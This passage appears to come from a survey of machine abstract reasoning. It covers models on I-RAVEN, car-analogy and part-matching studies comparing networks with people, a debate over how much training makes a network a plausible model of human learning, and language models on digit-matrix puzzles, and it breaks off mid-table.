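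ALANS avoids part of the objection because it infers rules without labels. ARLC (Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness), which Hersche and colleagues study, learns its rules from examples. It relies on being able to solve puzzles under all four of I-RAVEN's rules by adding and subtracting values in the grid.

| Rule | Missing value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The second value in the bottom row | 6, 6 → 6 |
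| Progression | Twice the second value minus the first | 3, 4 → 5 |
| Arithmetic | The first value plus or minus the second | 8, 7 → 1 |
| Distribution of three | The sum of the top row minus the two values in the bottom row | Top row 2, 5, 7; bottom row 5, 7 → 2 |

ARLC encodes each value as a vector so that one simple operation on two vectors adds their values and another subtracts them. To learn a rule, it only has to learn which panels to add and which to subtract. Each learned rule predicts the missing panel with some confidence, and ARLC weights the predictions by that confidence. Because these operations are smooth, ordinary training can adjust the choices gradually.

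ARLC solved almost all of I-RAVEN's centre puzzles. To test it further, Hersche and colleagues made I-RAVEN-X, which widens the grid from three columns to ten and raises the number of possible values from 10 to as many as 1,000. ARLC's accuracy stayed high, without retraining for the larger values. By contrast, networks trained on PGM fail when sizes go beyond the trained half of a ten-step scale. But Hersche and colleagues gave ARLC the correct attribute values instead of pictures, which removes perception as a cause of failure. They also built addition and subtraction into its encoding, and these work the same way for 800 as for 8. This form of rule would not cover PGM's AND, under which the third picture keeps only what the first two share, because AND is neither a sum nor a difference of values.

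Systems such as ESBN, OCRA and SLOT-DWN use no lists of rules or attributes and learn only from the correct answers. Webb, Sinha and Cohen stress that ESBN contains no symbolic machinery and that its symbol-like labels emerge in training. The designers still build these networks to compare objects in pairs, which is a large part of what the Abstract Reasoning Tasks require.

In SLOT-DWN, the wiring of the first look-up tables is fixed so that each one compares the same bit of two objects. When Eren and colleagues let the network learn this wiring instead, its score fell from 88.5% to 65.9% on matching relations and from 84.4% to 67.1% on distribution of three. With a few hundred training problems, the network did not learn on its own to compare the same bit of each object.

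## People and networks on the same car analogies

OCRA, SLOT-DWN and the other networks with built-in structure still train on examples of the task before the test, whereas people who take Raven's test get almost no such practice. In *Visual Analogy*, Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave the same 128 problems to 79 people, to two networks trained on analogies, and to a third system that had learned to recognise car parts but had never trained on an analogy. The problems show cars instead of geometric shapes, but as in a matrix puzzle, the solver has to find a relation in one place and apply it in another.

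### A car is to its door as another car is to what?

Each problem is a 2 × 2 grid with the last picture missing. Picture A shows a whole car, such as a sedan, and picture B shows a region of it, such as a door and window. Picture C shows a different type of car, such as an SUV. The solver picks picture D from four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

| Option | What it shows in this example |
|---|---|
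| Right answer | The SUV's door and window |
| Wrong region | A view of the SUV that cuts across the door and window |
| Wrong car | The sedan's door and window |
| Wrong in both ways | A wrongly cut region of the sedan |

The team varied three factors. The two cars could face the same way or different ways. The region could be a natural part of the car or a "piece" that cuts across several parts. The region could also be visible in the picture of the whole car or hidden, as when the car faces away from the viewer and the answer is its headlight. This gave eight types of problem, with 16 problems each.

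The participants, aged 24 to 73, came from Mechanical Turk, and each solved 32 problems. They first did one practice problem unrelated to cars, in which a gas pump is to a lawnmower as a battery is to a flashlight because one powers the other. They had no time limit and received no feedback.

People averaged 61% correct, but individual scores ranged from 9% to 97%. When they made a mistake, they usually picked an option that was wrong in only one way. According to the longer journal version of the study, *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people averaged 65% when the cars faced the same way and 56% when they didn't, 64% on parts and 58% on pieces, and 63% on visible regions and 59% on hidden ones.

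### Two networks trained on analogies

The team generated 30,000 car analogies, trained both networks on 27,000 of them and kept 3,000 for validation. The training pictures had random backgrounds, lighting, camera angles and paint, and none of them appeared in the problems that people solved.

The Siamese Network turns the pair A and B into a list of 512 numbers, and does the same for C with each option. Training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together and the lists for other pairs further apart. The network then chooses the option whose list is closest to the list for A and B.

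The Relation Network shares its name with the module inside WReN but works differently. It joins the features of the two pairs and passes them through further layers, which estimate the probability that both pairs show the same relation.

### A model that compares parts

The third system, the part-based comparison model (PCM), contains a network trained on 30,000 computer-generated pictures of whole cars. The network learned to label each pixel as background or one of 31 car parts, and to name the type of car. The model's remaining steps are fixed arithmetic.

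PCM describes each picture with 18 numbers. Thirteen of them give the share of the car's pixels that belong to each of 13 broader parts, such as doors, windows and wheels. The other five give the probabilities that the car is a sedan, SUV, station wagon, truck or minivan. If f(A) is the list for picture A, PCM chooses the option D that makes this quantity smallest:

1 − cos( f(B) − f(A), f(D) − f(C) )

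The first difference represents the change from the whole car to its region, and the second represents the change from the other car to an option. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, so PCM picks the option that makes the angle between them smallest. Psychologists and language researchers have long used a similar rule for words. For example, early word-vector systems could get from "king" to "queen" by subtracting "man" and adding "woman" (*Large Language Models Provide Support for the Theory of Analogy*, 2026).

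This invented example has only four kinds of part and two types of car. The sedan in picture A is 20% door, 20% window, 10% wheel and 50% other parts, and picture B is 60% door and 40% window. The SUV in picture C is 30% door, 20% window, 10% wheel and 40% other parts.

| Change | Door | Window | Wheel | Other parts | Sedan | SUV | Angle to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
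| C to right answer | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5° |
| C to wrong region | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 68° |
| C to wrong car | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1 | −1 | 69° |
| C to wrong in both ways | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1 | −1 | 85° |

The right answer wins easily. The option that is wrong in both ways comes last, and people rarely chose it either.

### Scores and fit

Ichien and colleagues measured how closely each system matched people by calculating the root mean square of the differences between the system's accuracy and people's on the eight problem types. A smaller value means a closer match.

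| | Accuracy | Deviation from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | |
| Siamese Network | 38% | .24 |
| Relation Network | 53% | .17 |
| PCM | 61% | .07 |

The deviation is a weaker measure of the pattern of errors than it seems. People's scores vary little between the problem types, so a system that scored 61% on all eight would deviate by only about .06. PCM's .07 mostly reflects its overall accuracy. The Siamese Network's average is 23 points below people's, so its deviation must be at least .23. The journal paper's figures of .17 for the Siamese Network and .23 for the Relation Network therefore can't both be right, and are probably swapped. That paper also gives the Relation Network 56% instead of 53%.

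Better evidence for PCM is that, for all three factors, it did worse in the same conditions as people did. Both trained networks did worse when the cars faced different ways, but neither matched people's pattern on all three factors. This evidence is fairly weak because each condition has only 64 problems. People's four-point advantage on visible regions would amount to two or three problems for a system that tries each one once.

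PCM's accuracy is also slightly inflated because Ichien and colleagues chose one of its settings using the test. They halved the size of its input pictures because this gave the best results on labelling parts and on the analogy problems themselves.

### The Relation Network's shortcut

The wrong-car option shows the same region of the same car as picture B, so a solver can often find the right answer by choosing the option that looks most like B but isn't identical to it. To check whether the systems relied on this shortcut, the team removed A and C, the pictures of whole cars, and ran all three systems again.

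The Siamese Network and PCM fell to chance. The Relation Network still got 53%, and according to the journal paper it gave exactly the same answers as before. It had not used the whole cars, so it can't have compared how each region relates to its car. Its accuracy, not far below people's, came entirely from matching pictures by appearance. A context-blind model exposes the similar flaw in RAVEN's answer options, but it would have missed this shortcut, which needs picture B as well as the options.

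This control also raises doubts about how well the problems measure analogical reasoning, as Ichien and colleagues acknowledge. If a system can solve about half of the problems without any analogy, people may have solved some that way too, and the team reports no such control for people.

More training of the same kind would probably not have helped, since both networks stopped improving by about 10,000 training problems. The Relation Network did well on validation problems but much worse on the 128 test problems. The wrong options may explain part of the drop, because the test deliberately pairs a part with a badly cut piece of the same region, while the training problems drew their wrong regions at random. Hill and colleagues had found that the choice of wrong options strongly affects what a network learns.

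In another control, the team replaced the Relation Network's pixel input with PCM's 18 numbers. The network no longer used the shortcut, but its overall accuracy didn't rise. A good description of the parts was therefore not enough for it to learn the analogy, which suggests that PCM's performance depends largely on its built-in comparison rule.

### Marking the same spot on another car

The journal paper adds a task without answer options. Forty-two students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took part. On each trial they saw a car with a red and a green marker on it and dragged two markers to the corresponding places on a different car. The markers were on wheels, bumpers and roofs. The two cars either faced the same way or differed in orientation by 120 degrees.

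To test the systems on this task without further training, the team cut out a square patch around the marker and used it as picture B. It then slid a window across the second car in steps of five pixels, treated each of the hundreds of patches as an answer option, and took the best one as the system's choice. The table gives the distance between that choice and people's average marker position. The ranges cover six window sizes, from 100 to 150 pixels.

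| | Cars facing the same way | Cars facing different ways |
|---|---|---|
| PCM | 17–20 pixels | 28–43 pixels |
| Relation Network | 37–61 pixels | 63–85 pixels |
| Siamese Network | 66–98 pixels | 73–108 pixels |

The cars were about 317 pixels wide. Individual people's markers were about 6 pixels from the group's average when the cars faced the same way and about 15 pixels from it when they didn't. PCM was much closer to the average than the networks were, but still two to three times as far from it as a typical person.

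The task suits PCM because its network had learned to label wheels, bumpers and roofs, which are the places marked. The trained networks had to handle a new format and hundreds of options. The task still confirmed how the Relation Network worked. Its map of the best matches was the same with and without the pictures of whole cars, and when the team replaced the marked patch with a blank one, the network's best matches were in the background.

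### How far the comparison reaches

Ichien and colleagues conclude that training on large numbers of one type of analogy problem is unlikely to produce reasoning that generalises. They think people learn general-purpose descriptions of objects and then compare them. Their evidence comes from only two networks and one kind of object. Each type of car was a single 3D model, so the 27,000 training problems repeatedly showed the same five cars.

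PCM was also trained extensively, on 30,000 pictures with a part label on every pixel. These labels provide far more information than 27,000 analogies labelled only with the correct option. The study therefore compares two uses of a similar number of training examples, and found that learning about cars worked better than learning about car analogies. PCM's comparison rule would work for any list of numbers, but its list of 13 car parts doesn't apply to chairs or horses.

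Both trained networks were also small and learned from scratch, and much larger general models behave differently. On *VisAnalog* (2026), which uses photographs in analogies of the same form, OpenAI's o3 (2025) answered 77.4% of one-step problems and 30.7% of four-step problems. People scored 100% and 90% in a rough check on a sample of the problems. Newer models do well on a simpler test that sets appearance against relation. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues showed models two pictures that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and were labelled with a made-up name. The model then had to choose which of two further pictures the name also fitted, one with the same pattern in new shapes and the other with the old shapes in a different pattern.

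GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the shared pattern every time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 32% and 43% of the time, but these rates rose to 83% and 100% when the prompt told them to think step by step. Neural networks can therefore avoid the Relation Network's shortcut of matching by appearance. However, these models trained on enormous amounts of varied material, so their success doesn't contradict the claim about training on a single type of problem.

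### visiPAM: matching parts without training on matching

Webb, Fu and colleagues (2023), three of whom had worked on the car study, extended the approach beyond cars in *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping*. Their system, visiPAM, matches the parts of one object to the parts of another. Instead of PCM's list of car parts, it uses general-purpose image features from iBOT, a vision transformer trained without labels to fill in hidden patches of photographs.

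visiPAM represents each object as a graph. Every part is a node with a list of numbers from iBOT, and every pair of parts has an edge that records their relative positions. The system then looks for the matching that scores highest on this formula:

score = α × similarity of the matched parts + (1 − α) × similarity of the spatial relations between them

Both similarities are averages over the whole object, and α sets the balance between them. visiPAM also favours matchings that pair each part with exactly one part of the other object. With ten parts there are about 3.6 million such matchings, so it doesn't try them all. It starts by treating every match as equally likely and improves the matching step by step.

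The team tested visiPAM on pairs of photographs of cats or horses, with ten marked points on each animal. The system was given the labels of the points in one photograph and had to assign them to the points in the other. An earlier network, the Structured Set Matching Network, had trained on 37,330 such problems with cows, dogs, sheep and people.

| System | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Random matching | 10% |
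| Structured Set Matching Network (2018) | 46.6% |
| visiPAM, spatial relations only | 47.8% |
| visiPAM, appearance of parts only | 55.5% |
| visiPAM | 63.2% |

visiPAM made about 30% fewer errors than the trained network, without any training on matching. More than half of its lead remains when it uses appearance alone, however. iBOT is newer than the trained network, so part of the gain may come from better image features and not from the way visiPAM reasons. The spatial relations add almost eight points on top of appearance, which is the clearer evidence for the matching step.

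Webb and colleagues also compared visiPAM with 41 people who placed markers on chairs and animals, including analogies from a chair to an animal. People's markers were on average 8 pixels from the group's mean position when both objects were of the same kind, and 32 pixels when they weren't. Over all the problems, visiPAM's markers were 25 pixels from people's mean position, compared with 20 for individual people. visiPAM's markers tended to be further from that mean on problems where people disagreed more (a correlation of 0.70). For this test, visiPAM received 3D models of the objects, while people saw 2D pictures. Its part-recognising network had trained on man-made objects but not on animals.

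Many of visiPAM's errors on photographs came from confusing left and right, such as a horse's left and right feet. It also matched only 42.5% of the points on aeroplanes, which appear from many angles. It doesn't find rules such as progression or XOR, so its success is evidence about comparing structures, not about solving matrix puzzles.

### Later evidence on general features

Later work on matching points between photographs tests the claim about task-specific training more widely. In *Jamais Vu*, Mariotti, Du and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on labelled points, such as an animal's eyes and nose, match those points better than general pretrained features do, but often do worse on the object's unlabelled points.

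Training on the task doesn't have to have this effect. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) started from general features and a few labelled points, then had the network find more reliable matches during training and spread them across the object's surface. This raised accuracy on points absent from training by 5.1 percentage points over the previous best method. The cause seems to be how few points the labels cover, much as the Relation Network's trouble came partly from problems that didn't require it to compare whole cars.

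Like visiPAM, general features struggle with symmetrical and repeated parts. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Semantically Consistent Visual Features via a Simple 3D Prior*, Day and Mac Aodha (2026) report that these features often outperform purpose-built matchers but still confuse left with right, and a car's front wheel with its back one.

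## Is training on a million puzzles a plausible model of human learning?

Ichien and colleagues ran their car experiment to test a general objection to the networks in this field. People who take Raven's test get general instructions and no other training. More practice would defeat the purpose, because psychologists use the test to measure how people handle new information. The team therefore thinks that a network that needs vast numbers of matrix puzzles is doing something fundamentally different from human reasoning. Małkiński and Mańdziuk, who design such networks themselves, raise a similar doubt in their survey.

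Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People solve matrix puzzles after brief instructions.
2. The networks need tens of thousands to a million puzzles of the same kind.
3. A good model of human learning must manage with roughly the experience that people have.
4. So these networks are not good models of human learning.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but there are reasons to doubt each of them.

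### How many puzzles the networks need

Someone who solved one puzzle a minute for eight hours every day would need 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to work through PGM's 1.2 million training puzzles once. RAVEN's 42,000 would take about 88 days, and the 60 items in Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices would take an hour.

These figures understate the difference, because networks usually go through their training set many times. Each of Ichien and colleagues' two networks went through its 27,000 car analogies 100 times. Our imaginary person would need more than 15 years to work through the resulting 2.7 million analogies.

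However, a network might not need all the puzzles it gets. Zhang and colleagues trained CoPINet on progressively smaller parts of each training set and tested it on the full test set every time. At each step, they halved the RAVEN training set and cut the PGM training set to a quarter. The middle column shows how long our imaginary person would take.

| RAVEN training puzzles | Time for a person | CoPINet's score |
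|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 88 days | 91.4% |
| 21,000 | 44 days | 86.4% |
| 10,500 | 22 days | 80.9% |
| 5,250 | 11 days | 74.5% |
| 2,625 | 5 days | 65.6% |
| 1,316 | 3 days | 57.7% |
| 658 | 11 hours | 44.5% |

| PGM training puzzles | Time for a person | CoPINet's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 2,500 days | 56.4% |
| 300,000 | 625 days | 43.9% |
| 75,000 | 156 days | 32.4% |
| 18,750 | 39 days | 22.1% |
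| 4,688 | 10 days | 18.4% |
| 1,172 | 2 days | 15.5% |
| 293 | 5 hours | 14.7% |

The RAVEN curve mostly shows how quickly CoPINet learns to use the flaw in that dataset's answer options, so the PGM curve is the better guide. After 18,750 PGM puzzles, CoPINet scored 22.1%, about what a context-blind network can reach. From there, each fourfold increase in training puzzles added 10 to 13 points. As a crude extrapolation, if each further fourfold increase added 12.5 points, CoPINet would pass 80% after about 19 million puzzles, which would take our imaginary person 110 years.

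Tao Zhuo and Mohan Kankanhalli ran a similar experiment in 2021, when they introduced the Dual-Contrast Network. With the full training sets, their network scored 93.6% on RAVEN and 68.6% on PGM. They then halved both sets repeatedly. Małkiński and Mańdziuk reproduce the resulting curves for two networks and conclude that accuracy falls rapidly as the training set shrinks. They also report that ARNe, a version of WReN with a transformer added, scored only 19.7% on RAVEN but improved substantially when its designers made the dataset five times larger.

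But these figures are for particular networks. Trained on the same 1.2 million PGM puzzles, a plain convolutional network scored 33.0% and MLRN 98.0%. The Slot-Abstractor, whose design already included part of what the other networks had to learn, did better with 240,000 puzzles than CoPINet did with 300,000.

Training also usually gives networks the right answer to every puzzle, while people taking Raven's test get no feedback after the first items. Some networks train without the answers. Noisy Contrast and Decentralization (NCD), a 2021 method that Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe, labels the two complete rows of each puzzle as good and the bottom row as bad, whichever of the eight options completes it. One of the eight options is actually right, but the network can still learn to tell good rows from bad ones. It then picks the option whose row looks most like a good one. NCD scored 48.2%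 on I-RAVEN, slightly more than the 46.1% that CoPINet reached with the answers, but it still trained on tens of thousands of puzzles.

Nearly all the networks that start without built-in comparisons therefore need a great deal of practice on matrix puzzles. But the amount varies so much with the design that it can't be a fixed property of neural networks.

### What people bring to the test

Nobody gives people thousands of matrix puzzles before the test, but people don't always do well after brief instructions. In Barrett and colleagues' informal trials on PGM puzzles, the people who did well had a lot of experience with such tests. Even they can't have seen anything like a million puzzles. A hundred hours of practice at one puzzle a minute would be 6,000 puzzles, half a percent of PGM's training set.

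Barrett and colleagues, citing research on practice and coaching, explain that preparation can spoil the test because people learn tricks that solve this kind of puzzle without general reasoning.

Experience also matters over much longer periods. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn compiled test results from 14 countries and found that average scores had risen by 5 to 25 IQ points in a single generation. Some of the best evidence came from the Netherlands, where the army gave nearly all 18-year-old men a test made of 40 Raven items. The share who got more than 24 items right rose from 31% in 1952 to 82% three decades later. Genes can't change that fast, so something in people's surroundings must have made them better at the puzzles.

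Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum suggested in 2013 what this might be. They compared the answers of people born around 1940 with those of people born around 1990, and concluded that the younger group was better at matching objects by their role in a pattern when the objects had little in common. The earlier puzzle with circles, squares and triangles requires this, because the three triangles that end the top row and the four squares that end the middle row play the same part but differ in shape and number. On this account, people learn a way of looking for patterns from the culture they grow up in, and apply it to the test.

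In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell also argues that people use analogy constantly throughout their lives, whenever a situation reminds them of an earlier one. For example, they understand a "bridge loan" or "bridging the gender gap" by extending what they know about bridges over rivers. If she is right, an adult who has never seen a matrix puzzle has still spent decades practising one of the main skills it requires.

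The first premise is therefore true if it means that people need little practice on matrix puzzles, but false if it means that they need little experience of any kind.

### Reusing what a network learned elsewhere

If people bring so much knowledge to the puzzles, a fairer comparison would let a network learn other tasks before giving it the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues criticise their own field on this point in the paper that introduced CoPINet. They write that psychologists designed the task to test people who had not trained for it, and that researchers' turning it into a learning problem is "contradictory to why the task was started". They add that hardly anyone had measured whether knowledge from another task could help with this one. Hongjing Lu, a co-author, later worked on the car study.

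In *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, Lampinen and McClelland (2020) studied this sort of reuse directly. They begin by noting that someone who has always tried to win at poker can try to lose when asked, and do it quite well the first time. Their network does something similar in three steps.

The network first represents each task as a list of numbers, called the task representation, which it computes from either a description in words or examples of correct behaviour. A second component uses this list to set the weights of the part that carries out the task, so a different list produces different behaviour. Finally, the network learns operations that turn one task's list into another's, which Lampinen and McClelland call meta-mappings.

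To learn the meta-mapping "try to lose", the network gets the lists for winning and losing at several games, such as blackjack, hearts and rummy, and learns how to change one into the other. It then applies the same change to its list for winning at poker, which produces a list for losing at poker, something the network has never practised.

A simpler case uses polynomials, which are formulas such as 2*x* + *y*². Each basic task is to calculate the value of one formula, and a meta-mapping might multiply a formula by 3. Given the pairs *x* → 3*x* and *x* + *y* → 3*x* + 3*y*, the network should be able to turn *y*² into 3*y*². Lampinen and McClelland trained the network on 20 meta-mappings and used 16 others to test whether it could learn a new one from a few example pairs.

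The team also tested the network on card games, picture classification, and a set of tasks learned by trial and error. Across the four areas, the network often reached 80–90% performance on a new task without any data from it, even when the new task contradicted what it had learned before. Starting from a transformed list also made later training on the new task much faster.

These results are good evidence that networks can reuse what they know instead of learning every new task from the beginning. They are weaker evidence that networks can do this with as little experience as a person has, because the network had trained on many closely related tasks and on many examples of how one task can change into another.

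None of the four areas involved matrix puzzles, but PGM would suit the method well. Suppose the held-out triples include a progression on the size of shapes. Training would still include XOR, OR, AND and consistent union on both the colour and the size of shapes. From these four pairs of tasks, which differ only in the attribute, a network could learn the change "from colour to size" and then apply it to the progression on colour. A network that succeeded would have done what Barrett and colleagues hoped for when they held out triples. The researchers could also describe the change in words, which would give the network something like the instructions that people get.

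Researchers have so far tested more modest kinds of transfer with matrix puzzles. VAE-WReN, a 2018 network, is WReN with an image encoder that learned to describe pictures before the rest of the network trained on the puzzles. It scored 36.8% on held-out attribute pairs, compared with WReN's 27.2%, and 24.6% on held-out triples, compared with 19.0%, so learning about pictures first helped a little. DeepIQ could apply what it had learned from matrix puzzles to an odd-one-out task, but the pictures in the two tasks were similar. In Małkiński and Mańdziuk's later experiment, networks that had already trained on I-RAVEN mostly needed fewer puzzles to learn about added lines, but they still needed hundreds or thousands.

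### Evolution, childhood and the designer's experience

The third premise is the hardest to assess, because it isn't clear what counts as people's experience. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) discusses this using the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, trained on Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours, while a professional gamer practised for about two. DQN still scored less than 10% of the gamer's score. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the gamer's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. Later versions of DQN reached 96% of the gamer's score, but they also needed hundreds of hours.

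A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game after years of solving similar problems, while the network starts from nothing, so the two are doing different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and took this as support for their view. People never start from scratch, they wrote, and "that is the secret to their success". They concluded that a model of human learning should start with the kind of knowledge people start with, such as that objects persist over time and that other people have goals.

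Some supporters of deep learning argue that evolution gave the human brain an enormous amount of training before birth. On this view, a million puzzles might be a fair substitute for evolution and childhood together. Lake and colleagues accept that people have a much richer starting point, whether it comes from genes or early experience, but they doubt that more training alone would give a network the same start. Evolution could change the structure of the brain, whereas training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure stays fixed. Researchers change that structure by trying one design after another. Part of the improvement on matrix puzzles from WReN to DRNet and PoNG came from years of this trial and error, which the number of training puzzles doesn't include.

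People did not evolve solving matrix puzzles, since Raven's first ones date from the 1930s, and few children see more than a handful. The comparison with evolution is therefore a good reason to let a network learn from pictures, objects, games and language before it takes the test, but not to let it practise on a million puzzles of the same kind.

Lake and colleagues also had data on a task for which people and machines had more similar amounts of relevant experience. The task was to look at one example of an unfamiliar handwritten letter and pick out another example of the same letter. People usually know one or a few alphabets, which the team estimates at no more than a few hundred letter-like shapes. In 2015 the best convolutional networks had an error rate of 23% after training on five alphabets, compared with 4% for people. After training on 30 alphabets, they still made two to three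 times as many errors as people. Lake's program, Bayesian Program Learning, matched people after training on about 150 letters from five alphabets.

That program's designers had built in the idea that letters consist of pen strokes. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to counting only the program's training. The designers could supply strokes because they had a lifetime of experience with writing, so the program depends on its designers' "pretraining". Botvinick and colleagues see no clear reason why knowledge built in by a person should be better than knowledge that a network acquires by training. All 19 authors worked at DeepMind, and three of them helped create PGM the following year.

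Botvinick and colleagues agree with Lake and colleagues that intelligence needs rich models of the world and a lot of prior knowledge, but disagree about how a machine should get them. Botvinick and colleagues prefer systems that learn with as little hand-made knowledge as possible, because designers can write down the rules of physics but probably not what a machine would need to know about conversation or Japanese cooking. They do accept very general built-in assumptions, such as those of a convolutional network. They also thought it too early to dismiss learning methods that need a lot of data, since newer versions of DQN already needed much less.

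Their point about designers applies to Raven's test. Mitchell describes a program by Lovett and colleagues that solved 56 of the 60 items in the Standard test without training on any puzzles. It describes the objects in each picture in logical statements, such as which shape is inside which. It then matches neighbouring pictures, describes how they change along each of the first two rows, and looks for the option that makes the third row change in the same way. But people had already divided the pictures into objects, and the designers had given the program a list of the properties and changes to look for.

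This program doesn't learn at all, yet it would fully qualify as a model of human learning if the only requirement were needing few puzzles. The amount of training therefore can't be the whole test. A comparison also has to account for where the rest of the knowledge came from, which is as much of a problem for hand-written rules as for a million training puzzles.

### Solving the puzzles and modelling the learner

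Researchers make several claims about these networks, and the objection affects them differently. The engineering claim is that a network with enough training can solve new puzzles from the same generator. This is true however many puzzles the training takes, since the best networks solve 99% of the neutral PGM puzzles. Lake and colleagues say their arguments have little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate people.

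Few people need a machine that solves matrix puzzles, so the engineering claim is interesting mainly if the methods are useful elsewhere. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list uses of the Relation Network in estimating body poses, labelling regions of images and recognising actions. But the network came from work on answering questions about scenes, before WReN applied it to matrix puzzles, so these uses are not strong evidence that the puzzles led to useful methods.

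Barrett and colleagues, who created PGM, never claimed that training on its puzzles models human learning. They wrote that their networks were solving a very different problem from the one people face in the test. Zhang and colleagues were less careful and described CoPINet's score as human-level performance, although they also called the comparison unfair.

The number of training puzzles counts against a network as a model of how people learn, but the trained network could still be a good model of how an adult solves a puzzle. SCL, for instance, tended to fail on the same puzzles as people in the study by Shang and colleagues, despite its very different training.

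The objection is weakest when it relies only on the number of training puzzles, because people also have an enormous amount of experience, and nobody knows how many puzzles that is equivalent to. A stronger version is that people learn about order, sameness and number from the world and can apply them to a kind of puzzle they have never seen, whereas the networks learn about them from matrix puzzles and often can't apply them to slightly different ones. After training on a million PGM puzzles without a rule on the colour of shapes, even the best network solves only 16.9% of the puzzles with such a rule.

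The replies do not answer this version of the objection, because training on a million puzzles can only stand in for a childhood if it teaches something that carries over as widely as what a child learns. The objection would not apply to a network that learned from other material and then solved matrix puzzles from instructions alone. General-purpose AI models are the obvious candidates, but they have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Even if they succeeded, it would still be unclear how much experience a model of human learning may have.

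## General-purpose AI models on matrix puzzles

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned this way from a web-based collection of more than 400 billion tokens. It had no training set of matrix puzzles such as PGM or RAVEN. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with college students on matrix puzzles.

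### GPT-3 and matrices made of digits

GPT-3 could not process pictures, so the team wrote its puzzles, the Digit Matrices, as digits in brackets. The rules come from Raven's Standard test. In this format, the earlier puzzle with circles, squares and triangles could look like this, with the first digit giving the number of shapes and the second their type (7 for circles, 4 for squares and 9 for triangles):

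| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| [1 7] | [2 4] | [3 9] |
| [2 9] | [3 7] | [4 4] |
| [3 4] | [4 9] | [ |

GPT-3 received the matrix with no instructions or solved examples. The text stopped at the opening bracket of the last cell, and GPT-3 had to continue it. Here the correct continuation is "5 7". A lucky guess is very unlikely, and there are no answer options to give the answer away. The team also tested GPT-3 on a multiple-choice version with eight options.

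The students, 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, each solved 32 puzzles after one example. GPT-3 scored above their average on every main type of puzzle. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.9 times the students' odds when the task was to write the answer, and 6.3 times when it was to choose from options. Some students beat GPT-3, and one solved every puzzle.

GPT-3 and the students also tended to struggle with the same puzzles, but the correlation across the 32 subtypes was only 0.39. Progressions made two-rule puzzles harder for both, cutting the students' odds of success to 41% of what they were without a progression, and GPT-3's to 7%. Shuffling the order of the digits in a cell had a similar effect in the logic puzzles.

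Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. They had invented the Digit Matrices for this study, so they were sure that GPT-3 had not been trained on problems of this type.

### Moving the blank

Even a new puzzle can have a format that suits a text predictor unusually well. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility with two small changes to the Digit Matrices. One change put the blank in a random cell instead of always in the bottom-right corner, and the other replaced the digits with symbols. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because GPT-3 was no longer available, and about 300 people recruited online.

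| | Original digits | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original puzzles. When the blank moved, the models' scores fell by about 33 points, while people did slightly better than before. GPT-4 was not confused about the task, because it located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix when asked, while GPT-3.5 located it in six. The models' scores on the symbol version are weaker evidence of reasoning ability than they look. Symbols have no order, so that version leaves out progressions, which had been a major weakness of GPT-3.

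A model can answer by continuing the text when the blank comes last, but it has to use what follows the blank when it comes earlier. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 had learned the rules in a general form. However, the prompt may also have hurt performance by telling the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, whereas people could first try out a rule on paper or in their heads. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left prompts that ask for step-by-step working, and models trained to reason, to later studies.

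### Letters in an unfamiliar order

Most of the argument that followed was about a different puzzle from the same study. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". Damian Hodel and Jevin West in 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell in early 2024, shuffled the alphabet, told the models the new order, and found that the models did much worse.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that these problems also require counting, which language models were bad at. To find the letter two places after "k" in a shuffled alphabet, a solver must locate "k" and count forward. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people.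 GPT-4 without code execution did significantly worse.

This is good evidence that counting caused much of the failure on letters, although the version with code was tested on only 120 problems. Counting doesn't explain the later result with the moved blank, because a solver can find the missing digit in a row of three identical digits without counting.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared four models with 42 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine and 62 adults. All of them attempted five short letter problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet, and then in a made-up list of keyboard symbols. They could consult the list each time.

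| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
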